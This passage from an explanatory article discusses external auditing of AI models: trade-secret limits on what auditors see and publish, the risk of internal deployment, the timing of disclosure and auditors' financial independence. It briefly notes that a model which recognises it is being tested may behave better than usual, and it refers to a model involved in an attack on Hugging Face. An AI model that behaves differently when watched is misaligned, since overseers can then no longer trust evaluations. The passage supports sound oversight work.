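Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and specialists who look for security flaws. A developer could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or use AI systems to summarise information that it can't share directly. This answers much of the concern about theft but leaves open what auditors may publish, since a trade secret can also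 be part of the explanation for a model's behaviour. For example, OpenAI removed from METR's report some details of how it had trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack, details of a kind that might help explain the model's behaviour.

Auditors also argue that testing a finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk may depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. The work on evaluation awareness suggests that activations are most directly useful for this last problem. For the others, early checkpoints, monitoring records and conversations with staff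 may matter more.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's principles, adds the timing of publication as another point of disagreement.

OpenAI wants time to fix the problems that assessors find before the assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a long delay could leave customers using the model without knowing about a problem.

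Closer access can also make auditors more dependent on the company. Embedded evaluators need the developer's goodwill, and few organisations have the skills to replace them. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and OpenAI has included rules on both in its programme. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed to analyse the transcripts in the time available.
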